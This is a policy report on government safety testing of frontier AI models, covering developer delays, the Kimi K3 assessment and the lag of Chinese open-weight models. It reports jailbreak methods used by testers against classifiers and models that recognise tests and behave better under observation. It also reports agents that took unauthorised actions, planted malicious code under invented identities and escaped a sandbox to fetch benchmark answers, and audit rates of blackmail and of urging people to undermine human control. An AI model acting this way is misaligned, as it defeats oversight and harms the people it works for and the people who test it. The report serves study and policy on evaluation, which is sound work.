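Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and used the cipher attacks to improve detection. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned the whole safeguard system instead of blocking only that attack. Testers found some of these weaknesses before deployment and others afterwards, but Anthropic doesn't say which ones were found before deployment or how long the repairs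 took.

Neither company mentions rescheduling a launch because of the findings. OpenAI says its work with UK AISI wasn't tied to an individual launch, and that ongoing collaboration can yield more than a single evaluation before deployment can.

Both accounts come from companies that chose which findings to publish and had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. But the companies admit to specific and rather embarrassing flaws, and the government testers have endorsed the accounts. It seems safe to conclude that outside testing improved the safeguards. It is much harder to say how much harm the testing prevented, because the testers had help that real attackers lack. For example, OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI and let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models.

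The two companies describe fixing only things around the model, such as classifiers, monitoring, enforcement and product settings. Neither describes retraining the main model because of a government tester's finding.

The Fable 5 episode of June 2026 is another case of an outside finding leading to a repair after launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, after the government approved their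 access on 26 June.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and it may not have improved safety much. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An outside finding can change a product without making anyone noticeably safer, so counting repairs would overstate the value of testing.

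### Who has held a model back

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying a model over safety. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the delay on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

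Anthropic had made a similar decision in April. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, so it gave selected partners access to let them strengthen their defences first.

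In November Anthropic again held back new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused their general release because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the release as delayed by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report, instead applied the six-week delay to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company had moved from November to January. The length of the release pause depends on when the classifiers improve.

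Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The newsletter still considers the training delay real, because Anthropic had disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

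Outsiders may have influenced some of these decisions indirectly. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with what Amodei calls "employee-like access", so it is becoming harder to distinguish internal tests from outside ones. OpenAI announced its delay the day before technology executives met President Trump, after a summer of incidents put the whole industry under pressure. But in each case the company presented the decision as its own, and no outside tester has claimed credit for it.

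GPT-5.6 is the closest case to a hold imposed from outside. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request to limit the release came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed the full launch at the government's request, and TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that the company had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand. Neither report cites a test result as the reason. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers.

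The published accounts from NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic and these reports on the 2026 delays describe no launch that an outside tester stopped on its own. There may be an undisclosed case, since only a few of CAISI's evaluation results are public.

The record has also become harder to check. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. If CAISI persuaded a developer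 to postpone a launch, the public might not find out.

Mandatory testing wouldn't necessarily give the tester more power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require a CAISI evaluation before release but would not let CAISI block a launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

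Developers probably act more readily on their own tests than on outside ones because their staff can start months earlier, see the whole system and take a concern straight to the person who sets the launch date. An outside tester typically arrives a week or two before launch, when customers may already be expecting the model. By then, developers can more easily act on a finding that needs a small repair than on one that requires a long delay.

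### What a short test can miss

Testers often work on an unfinished version of a model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a copy saved partway through development, and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer may change the model and its safeguards after testing, so a clean result doesn't quite apply to the released product, and a bad result may describe a fault the developer has since removed.

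Access is often limited as well as short. Axios reports that several testers may have to share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large evaluation. Good tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation firm EquiStamp, said a company had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

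Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames much of this on the voluntary arrangement, in which testers depend on companies for access and therefore "have to stay on their good side". This may make it hard for testers to refuse a three-day window, or to say publicly that it was too short. Some do refuse, as Apollo did when it decided to give no assessment of Opus 4.6.

A more basic difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports experiments by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, which placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The laboratory scored how often each model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, the highest in the study.

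DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score isn't reassuring, because its written reasoning also identified the scenario as fictional. The researchers thought the model wasn't sophisticated enough to act on this consistently. If they are right, later models will probably score higher.

The models Neo Research tested were already public, and a model can recognise an artificial scenario as easily after release as before it, so waiting for release doesn't remove the problem. Recognition undermines some tests more than others. A tester who asks a model to break into a practice network can check whether it succeeded, although a model that suspected a test could deliberately do badly. In a test of whether a model would deceive its operators if it thought nobody was watching, good behaviour proves little if the model has guessed that it is being watched.

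Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on how speculating about being tested affects the behavior of OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which it speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send prompts and read answers would have seen the better behavior and could not have corrected for it.

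Testers also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model had written this in its reasoning in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants outside testers to have the unedited reasoning, the model's internal activations, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to retrain the model. American developers seldom give them all of this before launch.

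A tester who downloads an open-weight model's weights has most of the model, so testing it for deception after release could be more reliable than testing a closed model before release.

### How far the American record carries over

The American developers made their repairs after building long relationships with government testers. Anthropic gave testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, unprotected versions of its models, documents on known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, and was in touch with them daily at critical times. OpenAI built special configurations so that UK AISI could attack one part of the system at a time. A Chinese developer that agreed to a first test by CAISI would have no such history, and both sides would probably start with much more limited access, such as letting testers only send prompts to the model for a few days.

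A developer in a rival bloc would also have good reasons to share less. Charnock and colleagues warn that deep access can reveal ways around a developer's safeguards, which would help attackers if they leaked. OpenAI describes its partners as allied governments, but if Moonshot or DeepSeek were as open, they would reveal to a rival government the weaknesses of a product that Chinese companies and perhaps Chinese officials use. An American company would hesitate just as much if the tester were Chinese.

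Even a good relationship with a developer doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI had worked closely with Anthropic for more than a year when it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Ticong describes one in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, who refused. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour, and tightened its containment and monitoring. A few weeks later, it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and every other organisation outside the United States. Nobody has said that the findings were the reason.

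Testing a rival bloc's model after release should lead to fixes more reliably when the flaws endanger the developer's own customers than when they don't. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI would have wanted to fix them whoever reported them. A Chinese developer with a similar hosted product has the same interest, and it can act on a report that arrives after launch. Without testing before release, users would be exposed for some days or weeks, and testers might miss the deeper kind of flaw that UK AISI found only by working with a developer for months.

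Other findings are harder for the developer to act on. If a tester reports that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer may have to add filters that annoy paying customers, or give up some of the model's usefulness. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted tradeoffs like these, partly because they had made public promises about safety and worked under a government that could force them to, as Fable 5 showed. A Western tester would have no comparable leverage over a company in Beijing unless the company wanted something from the tester's government, such as access to its market.

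The evidence that testing before release helps is weakest for models whose weights are published. Most of the documented American fixes would be useless for these models, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the classifier and the monitoring. Refusal training stays in the weights, so even a short early test might help a little, although others can undo that training. Neo Research found that a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max resisted it. An outside tester would surely have tried such a well-known jailbreak, and DeepSeek could perhaps have trained the model to resist it before release.

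Removing a dangerous capability or keeping the weights private is a much bigger step. In the public American record, developers have made decisions of that size themselves, except in the case of GPT-5.6, where the White House did. No outside tester is publicly known to have persuaded an American company to take such a step on its findings alone. A Western institute that gained early access to a Chinese open-weight model would be trying to persuade a foreign company to take one.

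## How quickly testers reached Kimi K3 and earlier Chinese models

Western testers came close to such an opportunity in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers 11 days before releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published joint test results in that interval.

### From launch to weights

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said it was working with the firms that would host the model and the maintainers of the software that would run it. Moonshot seems to have wanted the time for engineering, and did not describe it as a safety review.

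The post gives many benchmark scores but no results from safety tests. Moonshot did list "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot also said that, late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. The company was therefore relying on the model internally before the public could try it, the situation METR had warned about.

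Outsiders had limited access to K3 at first. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it was short of computing capacity. On 21 July the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, still called access "spotty" and said that few people had been able to try the model.

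UK AISI had said it would test K3 once the weights were public. But it published a preliminary assessment with CAISI on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline. CAISI was reportedly told in June to stop publishing, so that instruction must have allowed exceptions or lapsed.

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned. It also published a technical report and some of its software for running the model at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

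### What the two institutes found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests of hacking ability. One, ExploitBench, is a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. The model must first reach the vulnerable code and crash the program. Later stages include reading and writing the program's memory at will and taking control of what the program does next. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

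The second test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attack involves exploring the network, breaking into a web application, stealing credentials, moving between machines and finally extracting data. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

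The institutes compared K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, which in June had been the open-weight model most capable of hacking. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
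| Average step reached in the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of the network | not given | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the strongest |

K3 was clearly behind the closed American models, but it was better at hacking than the previous month's best open-weight model. The institutes listed four models that had completed the network earlier, all of them closed.

TechInformed notes that the later steps in the network test need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work. One completion in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, someone who can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,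 though, so a real attacker might not get ten attempts.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions. The comparison therefore overstates how far K3 trails the American models for an ordinary customer, who could get K3's full help but would face filters on the American models.

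The institutes called the assessment preliminary and said that K3's "hosting setup" had restricted them to a selection of tests. They did not explain the restriction, but they may not have wanted to send their private questions to Moonshot's servers, because a company hosting a model can see the prompts sent to it. CAISI normally uses several benchmarks to estimate each model's overall hacking ability on a single scale, but it used only ExploitBench for K3, and that estimate was less certain than the others. The assessment did not cover biology, chemistry or loss of control.

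Even so, the institutes' tests added information that was missing from Moonshot's launch post. Moonshot had placed K3 just behind the strongest American models overall, but K3 trailed them by much more in the hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have had few such answers to learn from. This hypothesis would explain why general benchmarks were a poor guide to K3's hacking ability.

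### Whether Moonshot responded

In four days, about all that Moonshot could have done was postpone the weights, and it did not.

Moonshot may have considered the findings before releasing K3. The institutes had found the model well behind the leading closed models, and a careful company could have decided from those results that the release was acceptable. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to keep its release date, since other firms were preparing to host the model and Moonshot could not serve all of its own customers.

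UK AISI and CAISI's assessment does not mention any contact with Moonshot, and Moonshot does not appear to have responded publicly before it released the weights, though they may have communicated privately. Moonshot very probably knew of the results anyway, because the South China Morning Post reported them on 24 July (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

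There is also no public record of Moonshot changing K3's safeguards in those four days. An independent audit in August found that a filter on the hosted version blocked most harmless biology questions. But the institutes had tested hacking, so the audit's finding doesn't show that Moonshot had tightened anything since July.

The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called the licence for the weights restrictive. According to TechInformed, some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must display its branding. Organisations that use K3 only internally are exempt from both conditions. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue and brand and have no connection with hacking, whether Moonshot settled them before or after 23 July.

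In July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that governing such systems depends on technical credibility of the kind UK AISI has. K3 barely tested that idea, because the institute's finding was not alarming enough to call for a delay. The chance that a Chinese developer would act on a serious Western finding, which mattered so much in the worked example, is therefore about as uncertain as it was before K3.

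### What tests on the weights added

UK AISI had promised to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which would have filled some of the gaps. It had tested those models on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, that included reverse engineering and attacks on websites. But on 25 November, almost four months after K3's weights came out, its blog listed no such tests of K3. The institute may have tested the weights without publishing the results, or published them elsewhere. It was also changing the security of its test environment that autumn, after the unauthorised actions by agents in its cyber tests, and this may have slowed its other work. NIST updated the joint assessment on 12 August, but the new version still listed the weights as forthcoming and contained no tests of them.

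In August, K3 attracted scrutiny because it had escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This was the escape from the British institute's test environment mentioned earlier. UK AISI and CAISI had not reported it in their joint assessment, and it isn't clear whether they knew of it before 27 July. It would have been more awkward for Moonshot than the hacking scores, because it concerned what K3 does without permission.

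The most detailed public comparison of the hosted and downloadable versions is Agarwal (2026), *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, which the small group Anzen Research published on 10 August. Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's servers, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. He also tested the published weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no outside filter.

The two versions behaved very differently. In a fictional scenario where K3 could blackmail someone, the hosted version did so in 4% of 100 trials and the downloadable version in 22% or 26%, depending on the scoring method. On a test of honesty under pressure, the hosted version scored 0.94 and the downloadable one 0.51. When Agarwal asked K3 to persuade people to undermine human control, the hosted version tried in 7% of cases and the downloadable version in 95%.

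Agarwal's results do not show whether the filter, the reasoning or both caused these differences, because he changed the two together. He worked alone, and his audit has not been peer reviewed. He used single prompts without tools, so he did not test K3 as an agent on a long task. He says all his logs are public, but he also notes that K3's individual answers to the biology and cybersecurity questions are missing from the public data.

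Some of Agarwal's results were reassuring. The downloadable version refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and only 4% of harmless ones, and it resisted a standard set of jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. He tested the weights as Moonshot published them and did not retrain the model to remove its refusals, the step that UK AISI worries about most. He asked Moonshot for a response on 6 August and had not received one when he published.

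The audit suggests a weakness in any test done between a hosted launch and a weights release. Testers at that stage see the model through the developer's filter, and the version that people later download may behave worse. Testers could still see that K3 would help with hacking, but the filter might have hidden other faults. A tester could avoid the problem if the developer supplied the weights, or an unfiltered version, before publishing the weights.

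### Moonshot's next model

On 23 October, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, again on its own servers first. Moonshot had removed hacking material from this model's training data, according to Constantin to avoid extending what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The original K3 had solved 33.3%.

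Nobody has shown that the July assessment led Moonshot to make the cuts. The US government was pressuring the company over other matters, and China's commerce ministry had drafted its export ban. But Moonshot did accept a somewhat weaker model to reduce misuse, and it published figures for the effect before releasing the weights. This makes it more plausible that a Chinese developer would act on a warning about an unreleased model.

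The cuts may not last once other people have the weights. In October UK AISI reported on its blog that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Protein models are quite different from K3.1 Pro, so the result may not carry over. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, and K3's weights have been public since July, so anyone with enough computing power can train K3 on hacking material.

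K3.1 Pro also shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, according to a results table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The two institutes had measured 32% for K3 three months earlier. The test conditions may have differed, but the new score is close to what the leading American models averaged in July. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

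### How the delays compare

The K3 assessment came out much sooner after the model's release than earlier government evaluations of Chinese models did. The table shows the time from each model's release to published results from CAISI or UK AISI. The figures for the two DeepSeek models are approximate.

| Model | Release | Published results | Delay | Were the weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
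| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | CAISI, September 2025 | about 8 months | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 days | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | UK AISI, July 2026 | about 3 months | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 days | no, released 4 days later |

These delays don't measure how long the testing took. CAISI's report on R1 also covered DeepSeek's V3.1, which did not come out until August 2025. The V4 Pro figure is for UK AISI's first public analysis, and CAISI may have published sooner. Institutes can also warn officials or companies privately long before they publish.

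The best comparison with K3 is the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025, so testing began within 24 days of its release. CAISI used eight benchmarks covering hacking, programming, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, K2 Thinking scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5.

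CAISI also measured censorship in four languages. In Chinese, K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. The published evaluation contains no test of safeguards.

The 36-day wait probably mattered little for most users, because few people had adopted the model. In its first month, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had in the same period. Low downloads are less reassuring about misuse, since a capable attacker needs only one copy.

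The institutes were faster with K3 partly because they tested less. They published results after a week, using one benchmark and one simulated network, both of which tested hacking. If done before the weights are released, a quick test like this could catch an obvious danger and give officials grounds to ask for a postponement. It could also give defenders and hosting companies a few days' notice. But it can't show how the model behaves after retraining, and it leaves little time for the repeated attacks and repairs that strengthened OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

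Moonshot released the weights of K2 Thinking at launch, so even a test finished overnight would have come after the first downloads. The institutes could publish their K3 results before the weights were out only because Moonshot had decided to release them later, and another developer could easily release its weights at launch.

Moonshot left a slightly longer gap of 12 days with K3.1 Pro. If UK AISI and CAISI had again needed a week, the company would have had five days to consider their results. UK AISI had not posted about the model on its blog by 25 November.

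## How much warning the lag of foreign models gives

Western officials get some warning about Chinese models from earlier American ones, even without early access to the Chinese models. How much warning they get depends on the lag, the time between the release of a leading model and that of a foreign or open-weight model of similar measured capability.

### The argument and what it assumes

80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that whatever worries people about the most powerful American AI, they should "expect it from China about six months later". UK AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare.

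In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments can't indefinitely keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner proposed treating the gap between leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

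In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by delaying open releases for a while. They can use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent.

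For the lag to give useful warning, a capability has to appear in an American model first, and the people who can defend against it have to find out. The Chinese model then has to develop along much the same path, or the defenders will prepare for the wrong thing. They also have to finish preparing before the Chinese model arrives.

One good reason to expect similar paths is that Chinese developers learn partly from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. One form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Developers a few months behind can also buy training data for less and copy proven techniques. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without drafting. Much of that estimate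 comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that had little evidence on distillation to work from. If the estimate is roughly right, the amount of warning depends partly on how well American companies protect their models from imitation.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers test a Chinese or open-weight model, find the closed model that did about equally well, and count the months between the two releases.

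UK AISI measured this lag for hacking in July 2026, using 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 were meant for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

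GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network later used for Kimi K3, which put it just under seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall in a network because it plans poorly over long periods, even if it knows how to carry out the next step. Overall, the institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

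CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. That was as quick as the joint assessment of Kimi K3, although V4 Pro's weights were already public. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, used questions that developers should not have been able to train on. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and in PortBench a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

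To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with a capability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results if the probability of success is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

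Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

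*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually 5 percentage points apart. It measured how long after the first closed model crossed each threshold an open-weight model did the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers work by Lyptus Research, which compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete.

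| Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | just under 7 months |
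| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open-weight models, hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's published benchmark results imply about two months. UK AISI's short tasks give five months, CAISI's benchmarks give eight, and the simulated network suggests more than seven.

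Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. A developer can train on public questions, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on that kind of question. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 for benchmarks, because he found some brittleness in the model. The LessWrong analysis speculates that the gap is even larger on real work than on private benchmarks.

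Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch says an open-weight model has plausibly caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If Epoch required a higher score instead, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. The lenient rule makes the lag look shorter than Epoch's own index scores suggest. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

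CAISI's estimate has attracted the most suspicion. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that while CAISI found a widening gap, an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI hasn't released it. The LessWrong analysis adds that private tests can exaggerate the lag. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. Some supposedly private questions have also passed through American companies' servers, which could have helped those companies' models.

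CAISI addressed some of these objections. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the gap. Its eight-month estimate is consistent with the eight to ten months that the LessWrong analysis found on private benchmarks, although both used ARC-AGI-2. Eight months therefore seems a reasonable average for V4 Pro across those five fields. It is less clear whether the gap is widening. The LessWrong analysis suggests it has grown since January 2025, but UK AISI found it shrinking for hacking.

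Some widely reported figures measure differences in test scores rather than time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the difference had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. When both models score near the top of a test, a small difference can correspond to a long lag. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on one science benchmark in the evaluation that put it eight months behind overall.

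In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at three to six months. Since then, the United States had restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and American developers had made their models harder to distil. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months if the restrictions work. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that lowered Chinese models' relative standing.

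Defenders most want to know how soon a Chinese model will match today's best American one. None of these studies measures that, because they can measure a lag only after the later model has caught up. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 was already well ahead of both, and nobody could say how long that gap would last.

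### What the lag is worth in weeks

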